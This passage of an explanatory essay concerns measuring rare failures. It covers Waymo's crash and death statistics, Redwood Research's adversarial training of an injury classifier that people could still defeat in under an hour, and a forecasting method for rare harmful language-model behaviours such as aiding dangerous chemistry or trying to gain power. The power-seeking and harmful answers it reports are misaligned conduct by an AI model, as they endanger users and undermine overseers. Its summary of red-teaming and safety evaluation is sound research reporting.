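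An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, also found fewer crashes. It examined 50 million of Waymo's miles from 2021 to 2024. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo had 68 percent fewer crashes and 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the study, although its overall crash rate in Austin was 4 percent higher. The institute's president, David Harkey, warned that the current system for collecting crash data isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion, according to Infobae.

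Waymo's record is much weaker evidence about deaths. The company reports deaths only in a combined figure with serious injuries, and Clubic notes that it hasn't yet driven enough miles to separate the two. There has been at least one death. *Data*, a news report on the Phoenix service, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was struck by another car.

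At the national rate, we would expect about three deaths in 271 million miles. A fleet with that rate would have one or none about 20 percent of the time, so Waymo's total wouldn't be convincing evidence of a lower rate even if the motorcyclist's death were the only one. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for city streets because it includes motorways and country roads. The sharp fall in serious crashes makes fewer deaths likely, but only if the remaining crashes aren't unusually deadly.

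The miles also come from many versions of the software, since the record starts in 2019. Waymo added 50 million of them in the last three months, more than in any earlier quarter, but these are too few to show on their own that the latest version is safer than the national rate for deaths. The record also doesn't show how safe the cars are in new conditions. In May 2026, for example, Waymo paused its motorway service in several cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites.

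### Looking for rare failures

Random testing wastes most of its trials on easy inputs. If testers know which inputs are likely to cause failures, they can concentrate on those. Suppose an invoice agent has trouble only with handwritten invoices, which make up one in 1,000. If it handles 299 random handwritten invoices correctly, its failure rate on them is below 1 percent, and they add less than 0.001 percentage points to its overall failure rate. Reaching the same conclusion with randomly chosen invoices would take about 300,000 trials. But the testers have to be right that the agent almost never fails on the other 999 invoices in every 1,000.

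Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had people search for failures. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler and colleagues (2022) had a language model continue stories and trained a second model, a classifier, to reject any continuation in which someone gets hurt. At a strict setting, the classifier cut the share of injurious continuations on ordinary prompts from about 2.4 percent to 0.003 percent. The researchers considered this close to the limit of what they could measure. To show that the rate is this low, a person has to read about 100,000 continuations and find no failures.

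Contractors then searched for injuries that the classifier would miss, and the researchers trained it on what they found. This doubled the time a contractor needed to find another failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with a software tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without one. The training did not change the failure rate on ordinary prompts. The classifier was more than 99.99% reliable on random inputs, but a person trying to defeat it could still do so in under an hour. Redwood later said that its announcement had been too positive, given how weak the results were.

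*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at Anthropic for predicting failures that are too rare to appear in a test. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so every query has some probability of producing a harmful answer. Even if a test produces no harmful answers, researchers can estimate that probability for each query and see how the highest probability rises as they add queries.

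Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing dangerous instructions, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-a-million chance. The number of zeros has fallen by a third, from nine to six. Jones and colleagues found that it tends to keep falling by about the same proportion with each tenfold increase in queries. If that pattern holds, the riskiest of 10,000 queries would have a chance of one in 10,000, and the riskiest of 100,000 about one in 460. A company could learn from a small test that a harmful answer is likely once millions of people use the model.

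"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" found that model behaviours, including helping with dangerous chemistry and trying to gain power, could be forecast for up to 1,000 times as many queries as were tested. The forecast assumes that later queries come from the same mix as the test queries. If users start asking about something new, or an attacker searches for the worst query, the riskiest query may arrive much sooner than forecast.
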